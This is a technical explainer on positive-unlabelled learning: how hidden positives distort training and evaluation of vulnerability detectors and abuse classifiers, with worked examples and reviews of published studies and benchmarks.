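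Researchers developing methods for positive and unlabelled data often avoid the problem by starting with a fully labelled dataset. According to *Automated Machine Learning for Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (2024), they usually hide some of the known positives during training and restore their labels for the test. Real datasets have no such labels to restore. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022) points out that precision, recall and F1 on such data measure how well a classifier predicts which examples were flagged. Of the 51 papers it reviewed, only five reported precision and seven reported recall.

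Bekker and Davis describe a partial way around this, using a criterion that needs neither α nor c. It is the square of measured recall divided by the share of items the classifier marks. Under SCAR, it equals true precision times true recall, divided by the class prior. The class prior is the same for every classifier tested on the same pool, so the criterion can rank them. For the classifier above, it is 0.8²/0.045, or about 14. The number means little by itself, and the ranking depends on SCAR holding.

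### A test with the same blind spot

Suppose the forum's 10,000 comments include 200 threats and 300 cases of coded abuse. Moderators have removed 100 of the threats and six of the coded cases, so the label frequency is 21%. Two classifiers each wrongly mark 20 harmless comments as abusive. Of the abusive comments each classifier finds, half the threats and 2% of the coded cases carry flags, the same rates as in the whole forum.

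| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 180 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Coded abuse found | 50 of 300 | 250 of 300 |
| True recall | 46% | 84% |
| Measured recall | 86% | 85% |
| True precision | 92% | 95% |
| Measured precision | 36% | 20% |

Classifier B is much better, since it finds 420 harmful comments to A's 230, but it looks worse by both measures on the flagged test set. Moderators had removed only four of its 200 extra cases of coded abuse, so the other 196 count as false alarms. The criterion from Bekker and Davis also wrongly scores A higher, at about 29 to B's 16.

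A larger test set labelled by the same moderators would give the same result with more confidence. The builder might even retrain B to stop "over-flagging" and end up with A. To find the blind spot, someone has to search for harmful comments without relying on what moderators usually remove.

### Training with latent vulnerabilities

Le and colleagues tested the effect of training a detector, LineVul, on some of the vulnerabilities its dataset had missed. These were older vulnerable versions of functions, which they had traced in Big-Vul and Devign. In each of ten rounds, they used 80% of the original functions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They added older versions only of vulnerable functions in the training set, and removed duplicates so that the same code could not appear in both training and testing.

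Most of the older versions were new to the dataset and added more vulnerable examples. Some matched functions labelled "non-vulnerable", and Le and colleagues changed those labels. They also tried filters to remove wrongly traced versions. The best filter discarded any version whose features were closer to the average safe function than to the average vulnerable one.

| Training data | F1 on Big-Vul | F1 on Devign |
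|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.290 | 0.531 |
| Corrected negatives only | 0.305 | 0.593 |
| Added positives only | 0.332 | 0.609 |
| Both | 0.350 | 0.613 |
| Both, with the best filter | 0.361 | 0.617 |

The largest gain was 24.5%, from 0.290 to 0.361. On Big-Vul, most of the gain came from the added positives, which raised F1 by 0.042 when used alone, while the corrected negatives raised it by 0.015. On Devign the two effects were closer, at 0.078 and 0.062, plausibly because the tracing had matched a far larger share of Devign's negatives.

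Even the "corrected negatives" figures do not measure only the harm from wrong negatives. A corrected function moves into the vulnerable class, so the detector gains a positive example as well as losing a misleading negative one. Dropping the suspect functions from training would have separated the two effects.

Le and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They report that the original detector's F1 could fall by as much as 38% if the datasets included all functions and counted the older vulnerable versions as safe. The two datasets left out about 89,000 of these versions and labelled 24,871 functions vulnerable. Including the missing versions would add about 3.6 hidden positives for every flagged one, close to the four in the running example. These hidden positives are unusually misleading because many differ only slightly from a function labelled vulnerable.

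The experiment also gives some evidence that recall measured on flagged functions can be too optimistic. LineVul, trained on the original labels, found 48.9% of the flagged vulnerable functions in Devign's test sets but only 32.9% of their older, unflagged versions. On Big-Vul, the rates were 20.4% and 15.5%. Under SCAR, the two rates should be about equal. The gap could well be larger for flaws that nobody has found, because somebody eventually found and fixed the ones in the older versions.

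Precision fell when Le and colleagues added the latent vulnerabilities to the training data, from 0.50 to 0.44 on Big-Vul with the best filter, and from 0.64 to 0.50 on Devign. They left the test labels uncorrected, so some of the new detections counted as false positives may have been real vulnerabilities. Training on a higher proportion of positives probably also made the detector flag more functions.

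If all flags were correct, the label frequency c were 20% and SCAR held, no classifier could have a measured precision much above 0.20. The original precision on Big-Vul was 0.50, so at least one of these conditions must be false. Many of Big-Vul's flags are wrong, its label frequency may be higher than Firefox's, and LineVul may have learned to recognise the kind of code that attracts security fixes.

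### Training with the labels of the time

Another way to measure how much hidden positives harm a classifier is to train it using only the vulnerabilities known at an earlier date. *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment by Jimenez and colleagues that did this for Linux, OpenSSL and Wireshark. Most earlier studies had labelled a file vulnerable from the moment a flaw entered it, even if nobody discovered the flaw until years later. Jimenez and colleagues compared those labels with the ones a developer could have had when training the model.

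The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for random guesses. With realistic training labels, the models averaged 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark. These scores are significantly lower than with labels assigned in hindsight, and low enough that there is little reason to use the models.

Sellitto and colleagues repeated the comparison on two PHP web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on twelve measures of each file, such as its length and the number of functions it calls. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes releases from different dates, the coefficient was 0.85 for phpMyAdmin and 0.79 for Moodle. They then trained on three consecutive releases and tested on the next. With hindsight labels and no rebalancing, the results were better than in cross-validation.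 When they kept only the vulnerabilities published before the test release, the results were worse and varied far more, and some coefficients were negative.

The order of the releases was therefore not enough to cause the drop. But Sellitto and colleagues applied the realistic labels to both the training set and the test set, so a model that correctly flagged a file with an undiscovered flaw would have been marked wrong. Some of the measured drop may therefore not reflect worse detection. Sellitto and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the small number of files still labeled "vulnerable", which fits Le and colleagues' finding that additional positives helped more than corrected negatives.

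*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports effects of a similar size for label errors in general. In the worst case, errors lowered F1 by 20.7% on average, and two data-cleaning methods raised performance by an average of 10.4%. These figures do not show how much of the effect came from vulnerable code labelled safe.

### Can large models ignore the errors?

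Hidden positives may do little harm. They are usually a small share of the negatives, and models pretrained on large amounts of text or code are little affected by occasional wrong labels. Under SCAR, where flagged examples are a random sample of all positives, hidden positives don't change the ranking even when they are common. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) notes that, by a variety of measures, classifiers trained on flagged versus unflagged items can perform about as well as the best ones trained on true labels.

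Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*. Using 75,000 Java programs, they trained models to identify which of 250 programming problems a program solves. They corrupted the training labels in two ways and tested the models on clean labels. "Random" errors replaced a label with any of the other 249, while "flip" errors always replaced it with the next one on the list.

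| Model | Clean labels | 50% random errors | 20% flip errors | 40% flip errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (small, trained from scratch) | 93.0% | 56.6% | 77.6% | 56.3% |
| CodeBERT (pre-trained) | 98.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT (pre-trained) | 98.3% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| UnixCoder (pre-trained) | 98.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 90.2% |

The pre-trained models lost only about two percentage points when half the labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that CodeBERT quickly learned the pattern in the correct labels and began memorising the wrong ones much later than the small LSTM did. The pre-trained models have about 125 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so larger models might do better.

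Hidden positives, however, resemble the flip errors because they all get the same wrong label, "safe". When half the labels in a class are wrong but scattered over 249 alternatives, the correct label is still by far the most common one for that kind of program. Wang and colleagues kept flip errors below 50% because above that rate a model would learn the wrong class as the true one. The running example exceeds that limit, with 80% of the positives wrongly labeled "safe".

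But h is only 4% in that case. The next table keeps the class prior at 5%, assumes SCAR, and varies the label frequency. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

| Label frequency c | Hidden positives per flagged one | Hidden-positive rate h | Measured precision of a perfect classifier | Measured AUC of a perfect classifier |
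|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.0% | 80% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.6% | 50% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 4.0% | 20% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.8% | 5% | 97.6% |

Measured precision falls from 80% to 5%, even though the hidden-positive rate (h) stays below 5% throughout and AUC barely changes. The highest score an ideal model can give equals c, so it falls in the same way. A low h is therefore not a good reason to ignore hidden positives. The Firefox dataset had an h of about 0.9% and still had four hidden vulnerabilities for every flagged one.

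A classifier's F1 can also stay stable while its performance worsens for users who can tolerate few false alarms. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) describes training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a large code model, to recognise security fixes using four differently composed datasets. F1 stayed largely stable, but when the added positives were security fixes with no CVE entry, the model did worse on a measure that allows very few false alarms. A moderator or security team with little time for false alarms would have noticed that loss. Because the changes were to the positive class, the result is not direct evidence about hidden positives.

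Experiments with artificial errors are also only a rough guide. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tests two structures of label error, using injected errors as a stand-in for real ones. Real hidden positives tend to cluster in categories that people find hard to notice or rarely report. Nearly every positive in such a category can be mislabelled, as on the forum, where 98% of coded abuse is labelled safe.

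It is therefore reasonable to ignore hidden positives when flags reach well over half of the positives in every important category, or when the user only needs a ranking and the flags are close to random. A large model might also recognise coded abuse from its earlier training and be less affected by the wrong labels. Its measured precision would still be poor, because the test set would count the unflagged abuse it detected as false positives.

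## How does positive-unlabelled learning work, and what must it assume?

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from flagged positives and a pool of unlabelled items, without treating the whole pool as negative. Because it has no labelled negatives, it needs extra assumptions. Most methods assume that every positive is equally likely to be flagged (SCAR), and they also need the class prior α or the label frequency c. Others assume that positives and negatives look clearly different.

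### Rescaling and weighting

Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), start with an ordinary classifier trained to predict which items are flagged. They divide its scores by c, the probability that a positive item is flagged. If the flagged items were selected completely at random from the positives (SCAR), this gives the probability that each item is positive. To estimate c, they hold back some flagged items from training and average the classifier's scores on them. If no negative looks like a positive, each of these items should score c.

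This estimate needs scores that match real frequencies. For example, about 20% of the items scoring 0.2 should carry a flag. The estimate also fails when the classes overlap. Suppose c is 20%, but many positives look ambiguous, so the average probability of being positive across all positives is only 80%. The held-back items then average 0.16 instead of 0.20. In the running example, where 1% of the items carry a flag, the estimate of α would be 6.25% instead of 5%.

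Elkan and Noto also proposed counting each unflagged item as partly positive and partly negative. If the flag classifier gives an unflagged item a score of s, its probability of being positive is

w = (1 − c)/c × s/(1 − s).

The item enters a second round of training twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w. In the previous section's example, 900 of the 1,000 indistinguishable comments are harmful, and moderators removed 180 of them. The score is 0.18 and c is 20%, so w is 4 × 0.18/0.82, or about 0.88. The 820 remaining comments then count as 720 harmful and 100 harmless, which matches the true counts.

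A cruder method keeps every unflagged item as a negative but gives more weight to mistakes on flagged items. Bekker and Davis show that, for a threshold of 0.5, the right weights are 1 − c/2 for flagged items and c/2 for unflagged ones. If c is 20%, a flagged item counts nine times as much as an unflagged one. Under SCAR, these weights put the dividing line in the right place, but the scores are no longer probabilities.

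### Picking reliable negatives first

Two-step methods look for unflagged items that are very unlikely to be positive and train on those. One of the older versions uses "spies":

1. Move some of the flagged items into the unflagged pool.
2. Train a classifier that treats the whole pool as negative.
3. Find the lowest score that any spy receives. Unflagged items that score below it become the reliable negatives.
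4. Train a new classifier on the flagged items and the reliable negatives.

Some versions repeat the last step, adding whatever the new classifier rejects to the negatives. One version stops when the classifier rejects more than 5% of the flagged positives.

These methods need the hidden positives to resemble the flagged ones. On the forum from the previous section, moderators had removed 100 threats and only six cases of coded abuse. If the builder picked ten of these posts at random as spies, there would be a 54% chance that none was coded abuse. The lowest spy score would then come from a threat, and most of the hidden coded abuse would probably score below it and be treated as "reliable" negatives.

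Bekker and Davis recommend two-step methods when the classes are clearly separated, because these methods then tolerate departures from SCAR better than methods based on the class prior. They expect methods that exploit SCAR to work better when the classes are close together. Two-step methods seem poorly suited to vulnerable code, since a vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by a single check.

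### Measuring error without negatives

Many newer methods instead estimate what a classifier's error would be on fully labelled data, and train the classifier to reduce that estimate. A loss ℓ(f, y) is the cost of the classifier f's output on an item whose true class is y, where y is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The risk is the average loss over the population:

R = α E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + (1 − α) E_N[ℓ(f, −1)].

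Here E_P is an average over positives and E_N an average over negatives. Nobody has a sample of known negatives, so the second term looks impossible to calculate. But the population is a mixture of positives and negatives, so the average over the population, E_U, obeys

E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] = α E_P[ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − α) E_N[ℓ(f, −1)].

Moving the positive part to the other side gives the missing term, and the risk becomes

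R = α E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − α E_P[ℓ(f, −1)].

The method penalises the classifier for every item it marks positive, as if the whole population were negative, and then removes the penalty for the share that should be positive. Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues introduced estimates of this kind in 2014 and 2015. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average for any fixed classifier.

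The running example can serve as a check, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The classifier marks 450 of the 10,000 items, 400 of them correctly. It misses 100 positives and raises 50 false alarms, so its true error is 1.5%. A developer who sees only the flags knows three things: α is 5% (by assumption), the classifier marks 80 of the 100 flagged items, and it marks 4.5% of the whole pool. The estimate is

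R = 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.045 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.015,

or 1.5%, which is exactly right. Treating flags as the truth gives 20 misses and 370 false alarms, an error of 3.9%. By that standard a classifier that marks nothing would be much better, with an error of only 1%. The PU estimate for that classifier is 5%, which is also its true error.

### When the flagged items are missing from the pool

In the formula above, E_U is an average over the whole population, including the flagged positives. This suits a project that collects its positives separately from a random sample of the whole population. In Big-Vul, however, the unlabelled pool contains only unflagged examples, and its share of positives is the hidden-positive rate h, which is lower than α.

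Using such a remainder without adjustment makes the classifier look better than it is. In the running example, the classifier marks 370 of the 9,900 unflagged items, or 3.74%. Using 3.74% in place of 4.5% gives an estimated error of 0.74%, about half the true value.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, derive the corrected version. With E_R for the average over the remainder, it is

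R = α E_P[ℓ(f, +1) − (1 − c) ℓ(f, −1)] + (1 − αc) E_R[ℓ(f, −1)].

For the running example this is 0.05 × (0.20 − 0.80 × 0.80) + 0.99 × 0.0374, which again comes to 1.5%. The simpler remedy, which they prove equivalent, is to put the flagged items back into the unlabelled pool when calculating the loss on that pool, so each flagged item appears twice, once as a positive and once as unlabelled.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the adjustment raised the accuracy of the unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% in one test and from 66.2% to 77.2% in a harder one. Without the adjustment, the methods got worse as the number of flagged positives grew, because each additional flag took another positive out of the pool.

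### Why the estimate can fall below zero

The last two terms of the unbiased formula, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − α E_P[ℓ(f, −1)], represent the loss on negative examples, which can't be below zero. But the difference is often below zero when calculated on training data. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed why this happens with flexible models such as neural networks.

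Suppose a model memorises the 100 flagged items in the running example and marks nothing else. Because it marks every flagged item, the first term is zero and the amount subtracted is the full 5%. It marks only 1% of the pool, so the estimate is 0 + 0.01 − 0.05, or −4%. Its true error is 4%, because it misses 400 of the 500 positives. Minimising the estimate would select this model over the useful classifier at 1.5%.

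The subtracted term is accurate only if the model treats flagged positives like other positives. A model with enough parameters can tell them apart. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains that such a model can lower the estimated loss by increasing the subtracted term instead of reducing the loss on the unlabelled pool. If the loss function has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely.

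Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under the part that should not be negative:

R = α E_P[ℓ(f, +1)] + max{0, E_U[ℓ(f, −1)] − α E_P[ℓ(f, −1)]}.

The floor alone would not be enough, because the memorising model would still get an estimate of zero, which is better than 1.5%. Their training procedure therefore also checks the difference on each small batch of data. When the difference falls below zero, the procedure adjusts the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising.

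*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) replaces the floor with an absolute value, so an impossible estimate directly counts against the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd report similar or slightly better accuracy with simpler training.

| Classifier in the running example | True error | Flags as truth | Unbiased estimate | With a floor | With an absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
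| Marks 450 items, 400 correctly | 1.5% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Marks nothing | 5% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Memorises the 100 flagged items | 4% | 0% | −4% | 0% | 4% |

Neither correction makes the estimate reliable on the training data. A model that memorised the flagged items and marked 400 others at random would get an estimate of exactly zero under both. Testing the model on flagged items held back from training would reveal the memorisation.

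The floor also makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) notes that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

Kiryo and colleagues tested their method on separating even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The unbiased estimate went negative on the training data, while the error on new data stopped improving and then rose. With the floor and the reversed steps, the error on new data did not rise. On four larger tests, with 1,000 labelled positives each, the corrected method beat ordinary supervised training on three and matched it on the fourth. The supervised classifiers had only about 250 to 560 known negatives, so the comparison mainly shows that a large unlabelled pool can be more useful than a few hundred negatives.

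### Finding the class prior

All these formulas need α or c, but counting flags gives only their product, and looking at the items' features does not separate them. If moderators removed 18% of one kind of comment, perhaps 90% of all comments of that kind are harmful and moderators catch 20% of the harmful ones, or perhaps 36% are harmful and moderators catch half. The data would look the same in both cases, however many comments there were.

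Choosing between them requires an extra assumption, most commonly that some recognisable group of items is purely positive. Under SCAR, the share of flagged items in such a group is c, and in a mixed group it is lower. Apart from chance variation, the highest flag rate in any group is therefore a lower bound on c, which gives an upper bound on α. Suppose 60 comments contain a particular slur and moderators removed 10 of them. Then c is at least 16.7%, and in a pool where 1% of items carry flags, α is at most 6%. The TIcE method uses a decision tree to search for the group with the highest flag rate.

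Any classifier gives a similar limit under SCAR: α can't exceed the share of all items the classifier marks as positive divided by the share of flagged items it marks. The classifier in the running example marks 4.5% of the pool and 80% of the flagged items, so α is at most 5.6%. If it raised no false alarms, the limit would equal the true 5%. Estimation methods search for the classifier that gives the lowest limit. They assume that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture that includes the distribution of positives. This is weaker than assuming that some group of items is purely positive, but by itself it gives no guarantee about an estimate from a finite amount of data.

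Bekker and Davis compared several estimators on 11 datasets under SCAR. TIcE and KM2, which compares the distributions of flagged and unlabelled items, gave the most accurate estimates. KM2 was so slow that they could run it only on small subsets. They consider it an open question which method works best in practice, because most comparisons use artificial data that satisfy the assumptions.

On the forum, where SCAR fails, these estimators would badly underestimate α. Moderators removed half the threats, so the highest flag rate in any group is about 50%. With 106 removals in 10,000 comments, an estimator that takes 50% as c gives an α of 2.1%. This is supposed to be a maximum, but it leaves out the coded abuse and is less than half the true value of 5%.

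Kiryo and colleagues tested how much a wrong value of α matters by training their method with values from 20% too low to 20% too high. On the handwritten digits, any error made the results worse, and low values did more damage than high ones. On the other three datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high could do as well as the correct one or better. Kiryo and colleagues think this is because a higher α triggers their correction more often.

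Those tests were fairly easy, since α was between 40% and 50% in every dataset. When positives are rare, an estimate of α can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the developer in the running example set α at 2.5% instead of 5%, the estimated error would be 3% for the useful classifier and 2.5% for one that marks nothing, so training would favour the latter. If the developer set α at 10%, the useful classifier's estimated error would be −1.5%, and training would reward marking too many items.

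Bekker and Davis note that, instead of estimating α from flags, a developer can take it from an earlier study of the same kind of data or from a smaller dataset with complete labels. Either would reveal the coded abuse if the people who made those labels could recognise it.

### When some positives are flagged more often

If the propensity e(x) is known, weights can correct for unequal flagging. Bekker and Davis describe the rule for a pool that contains both flagged and unflagged items. Each unflagged item counts as one negative, and each flagged item counts as 1/e(x) positives and 1 − 1/e(x) negatives, a weight that is zero or less.

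On the forum, a removed threat has a propensity of 0.5 and so counts as 2 positives and −1 negatives. A removed case of coded abuse has a propensity of 0.02 and counts as 50 positives and −49 negatives.

| | Number | Counted as positives | Counted as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed threats | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Removed coded abuse | 6 | 300 | −294 |
| Comments left online | 9,894 | 0 | 9,894 |
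| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

The totals are exactly right, but only six comments represent the 300 cases of coded abuse. If those six happen to use similar wording, the classifier will learn that wording. If moderators had removed no coded abuse, there would be nothing to weight. Some learning programs also can't handle negative weights.

Finding the propensities is harder. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) proposed learning them together with the classifier, alternating between the two until they fit the data. The method assumes that the chance of a flag depends on only some of the features, and the developer has to know which ones. This might work if removal depended on the hour of posting, because moderators were offline at night, while harmfulness depended only on the text. But on the forum, the wording determines both, so coded abuse that moderators rarely remove produces nearly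 the same data as harmless text that they leave up.

Bekker and colleagues report that allowing for unequal flagging improved classifiers even without knowledge of how the flags had arisen. That result should not be assumed to hold where no known feature separates the two effects. The 2025 paper *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* states that existing methods either require propensity estimates or make overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling.

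Hammoudeh and Lowd address a different mismatch, where the flagged positives come from one setting and the classifier will work in another. Spam is a typical case, because spammers keep changing their messages while legitimate mail changes slowly. Their approach needs old flagged spam, two pools of unlabelled mail (one old, one new) and the class prior for each pool. It also assumes that negatives look the same in both pools.

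One of their methods first uses PU learning on the old data to estimate how likely each old message is to be legitimate. It weights the old messages by these probabilities to create a substitute sample of legitimate mail. It then applies PU learning to that sample and the new pool, with the two classes swapped, to train the final classifier. The new spam can look entirely different from the old, because the classifier learns to treat whatever in the new pool is not legitimate mail as spam. If the legitimate mail also changes arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

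This would not by itself solve the forum's problem. The first step needs old flags that are representative of the old positives, or a separate method to correct their bias. If the old pool already contained hidden coded abuse, that abuse would become part of the substitute "legitimate" sample.

### When some of the flags are wrong

PU methods normally treat every flagged item as a true positive. This is a serious problem in Big-Vul, where Zhang and Chen could confirm only 40.5% of the "vulnerable" labels.

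Suppose that only 40 of the 100 flagged items in the running example are really positive and the other 60 are ordinary negatives. The useful classifier still finds 80% of the positives, so it marks 32 of the flagged items and correctly leaves nearly all the others alone. The unbiased formula counts those others as misses:

R = 0.05 × 0.68 + 0.045 − 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.063.

The estimated error is 6.3%, while the true error is 1.5% and marking nothing would give 5%. In this case, wrong flags would harm the PU estimate more than hidden positives harm the ordinary training that PU learning is meant to replace.

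Someone who knew that 40% of the flags were correct could correct the error. The classifier marks 32% of the flagged items and 4.5% of the pool. Since the share of positives in each group is known, these figures imply that it marks about 80% of positives and under 1% of negatives. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* likewise extends its corrections of measured performance to flagged sets that contain some negatives.

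This calculation works only if the wrongly flagged items resemble other negatives. In Big-Vul, many wrongly flagged items are functions a developer had to change along with the faulty one, so they probably differ from functions that no fix changed.

Another method, rank pruning, estimates how many labels are wrong in each class. It then removes flagged items with low classifier scores and unflagged items with high ones, and reweights the rest. This could help when flags are wrong at random. But a classifier trained on Big-Vul might give high scores to any function that resembles those fixes tend to change, and pruning would then keep the incorrect flags.

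### Which methods hold up in benchmarks

Papers on PU learning have used such different set-ups that their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks presented in 2026 were designed to correct this, and no method performed best in every setting on either one.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 methods on two collections of photographs and two small sets of letters and digits. They hid some positive labels at random, so their data satisfy SCAR. The table gives the accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, in the first of two tests on each. "Adjusted" means the flagged items were put back in the unlabelled pool.

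| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 80.2% | 71.1% |
| Unbiased risk, adjusted | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Non-negative risk | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| Non-negative risk, adjusted | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Dist-PU, adjusted (matches the share of predicted positives to α) | 87.1% | 72.0% |
| CVIR (selects likely negatives from the pool) | 85.5% | 78.8% |
| PUe (designed for unequal flagging) | 77.9% | 67.5% |

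Dist-PU had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 but was well behind CVIR on ImageNette. After adjustment, the older risk-based methods came within a few points of the best method on both datasets. PUe did poorly, which is not surprising on data where every positive is equally likely to be flagged.

In *PU-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets, varying the label frequency and the bias in the flags. A third-party summary of the paper reports that the non-negative method remained competitive with much newer ones. Every method did worse when some positives were more likely to be flagged than others. Methods built for such bias were less affected by it when only 5% of positives were flagged, but when half were flagged, some ordinary methods did better than the specialised ones.

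PU learning is still less accurate than learning from complete labels. In the same summary, the non-negative method reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for a fully supervised classifier. On ADNI, a set of brain scans, the figures were 65.8% and 82.0%. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* reports a gap of about 14% on CIFAR-100, which has more kinds of object than CIFAR-10.

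Results on these benchmarks may not carry over to vulnerabilities or harmful posts. About half the test images were positive in the two photograph collections that Wang and colleagues used, but in practice positives may make up 5% of a pool or less. A small error in the class prior does little harm when half the examples are positive, but it can equal a large fraction of the positives when only 5% are.

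### Tuning without known negatives

A developer has to choose a method, how long to train it and many other settings. Researchers have usually made these choices using a validation set that contains known negatives, which a real PU project would not have. According to Wang and colleagues, *PU-Bench* also used true labels for validation.

They recommend two substitutes, both calculated on flagged and unlabelled items held back from training. For a pool that includes the flagged items, "proxy accuracy" is

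2α × (share of flagged items marked positive) + (share of the pool marked negative).

Under SCAR, subtracting α gives the true accuracy on average. For the useful classifier in the running example, this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.955 − 0.05, or 98.5%, which matches its 1.5% error.

The other substitute, "proxy AUC", is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged item scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. It doesn't require α, and under SCAR it puts classifiers in the same order as the true AUC. But it can't be used to choose the threshold. When Wang and colleagues used it to tune one method, P3MIX-E, on CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier ranked images well, with a true AUC of 92.6%, but marked every image as positive.

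Tuning with proxy accuracy worked well for the adjusted risk-based methods. On CIFAR-10, the unbiased method reached 85.9%, compared with 86.5% when tuned on true labels, and the non-negative method reached 85.5%, compared with 86.4%. But Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% to 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

Both substitutes depend on SCAR, so they can't detect the forum's blind spot. Classifier A there finds most threats but little coded abuse, and classifier B finds most of both. Their true accuracies are 97.1% and 99.0%. With the correct α of 5%, proxy accuracy is 101.1% for A and 99.1% for B. This ranks the wrong classifier first, though the developer could at least tell from the impossible figure that something is wrong. With the α of 2.1% estimated from the same flags, proxy accuracy is 99.0% for A and 97.1% for B. Both figures are plausible, but they reverse the true accuracies.

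## Does positive-unlabelled learning help on vulnerability data?

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning has brought modest gains on vulnerability data, but in most tests researchers hid the labels at random, which is what the methods assume. The Firefox study is more informative because its flags came from real security advisories and its team had already searched for vulnerabilities the advisories missed.

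### From one Firefox release to a later one

In each test, Croft and colleagues trained a classifier on one release, tuned it on the next and tested it on the one after that. They used CodeBERT to turn each source file into a list of numbers and trained a random forest to separate flagged files from unflagged ones. Their baseline treated every unflagged file as a negative and gave the rare flagged files extra weight. They compared it with several alternatives:

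- Confident learning uses the classifier's own scores to estimate how many negatives are mislabelled, then drops the most suspicious ones.
- Rescaling divides the scores by an estimate of c, as Elkan and Noto proposed.
- One-stage learning averages the flagged files and the unflagged files, and keeps only those unflagged files that are closer to the unflagged average.
- Two-stage learning also trains a classifier on the files kept, and uses it to label the rest instead of dropping them.

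| Method | AUC | Recall on reported vulnerabilities | Recall on unflagged ones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.704 | 53.4% | 55.7% | 2.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.717 | 50.7% | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| Rescaling | 0.733 | 60.6% | 56.6% | 2.9% |
| One-stage learning | 0.734 | 53.2% | 57.2% | 3.2% |
| Two-stage learning | 0.773 | 65.9% | 63.3% | 3.0% |
| Known hidden labels supplied | 0.886 | 68.8% | 70.9% | 10.0% |

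Only one-stage and two-stage learning had a significantly higher AUC than the baseline. Two-stage learning closed a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and a model trained on all the labels the team had found. Repeating the flagged files until the classes were equal lowered AUC to 0.687, so class balance alone does not explain the gain.

For a security team, the improvement is small. An average Firefox release had about 103 known vulnerabilities. If each is in its own file, the baseline marks roughly 2,200 of the 9,600 files and finds 60 of the vulnerabilities, while two-stage learning marks about 2,300 and finds 68. Some of the apparent false alarms may be undiscovered vulnerabilities. But even if there were twice as many vulnerable files as were known, and the classifier found the unknown ones equally often, precision would only be about 6%.

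The 0.886 in the last row probably overstates what perfect labels would achieve on new flaws. The 22 releases cover about three years, so the training and test releases are roughly 100 days apart. Buffer overflows stayed hidden for 209 days on average, so many of them were in both releases, often in nearly the same file. A model trained with these flaws labelled could recognise those files again in the test release. Le and colleagues offer better evidence that additional labels help with other flaws. Their models trained with traced vulnerabilities found up to 80% of a set of latent vulnerabilities that tracing could not reach, about 2.5 times as many as models trained without the traced ones.

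Croft and colleagues also tested whether these methods could find the mislabelled files in the training release. The multi-stage approach found 55.5% of the known ones, but only 2.9% of the files it marked as mislabelled had a known vulnerability. That is about 46 of 1,600 files, compared with about 14 in a random selection of the same size. Confident learning had a precision of 4.1% but found only 11.3% of the mislabelled files. A one-class classifier, trained only on flagged files, had a precision of 2.0%.

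Two-stage learning therefore probably added many wrong positives but still improved the classifier. Each release has only about 20 reported vulnerabilities, so extra files that merely resemble the flagged ones may help a random forest generalise.

### Why rescaling changed the AUC

Dividing every score by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't change AUC. It shouldn't have changed recall either, because Croft and colleagues chose each threshold to balance recall against false alarms, and the best threshold would scale with the scores.

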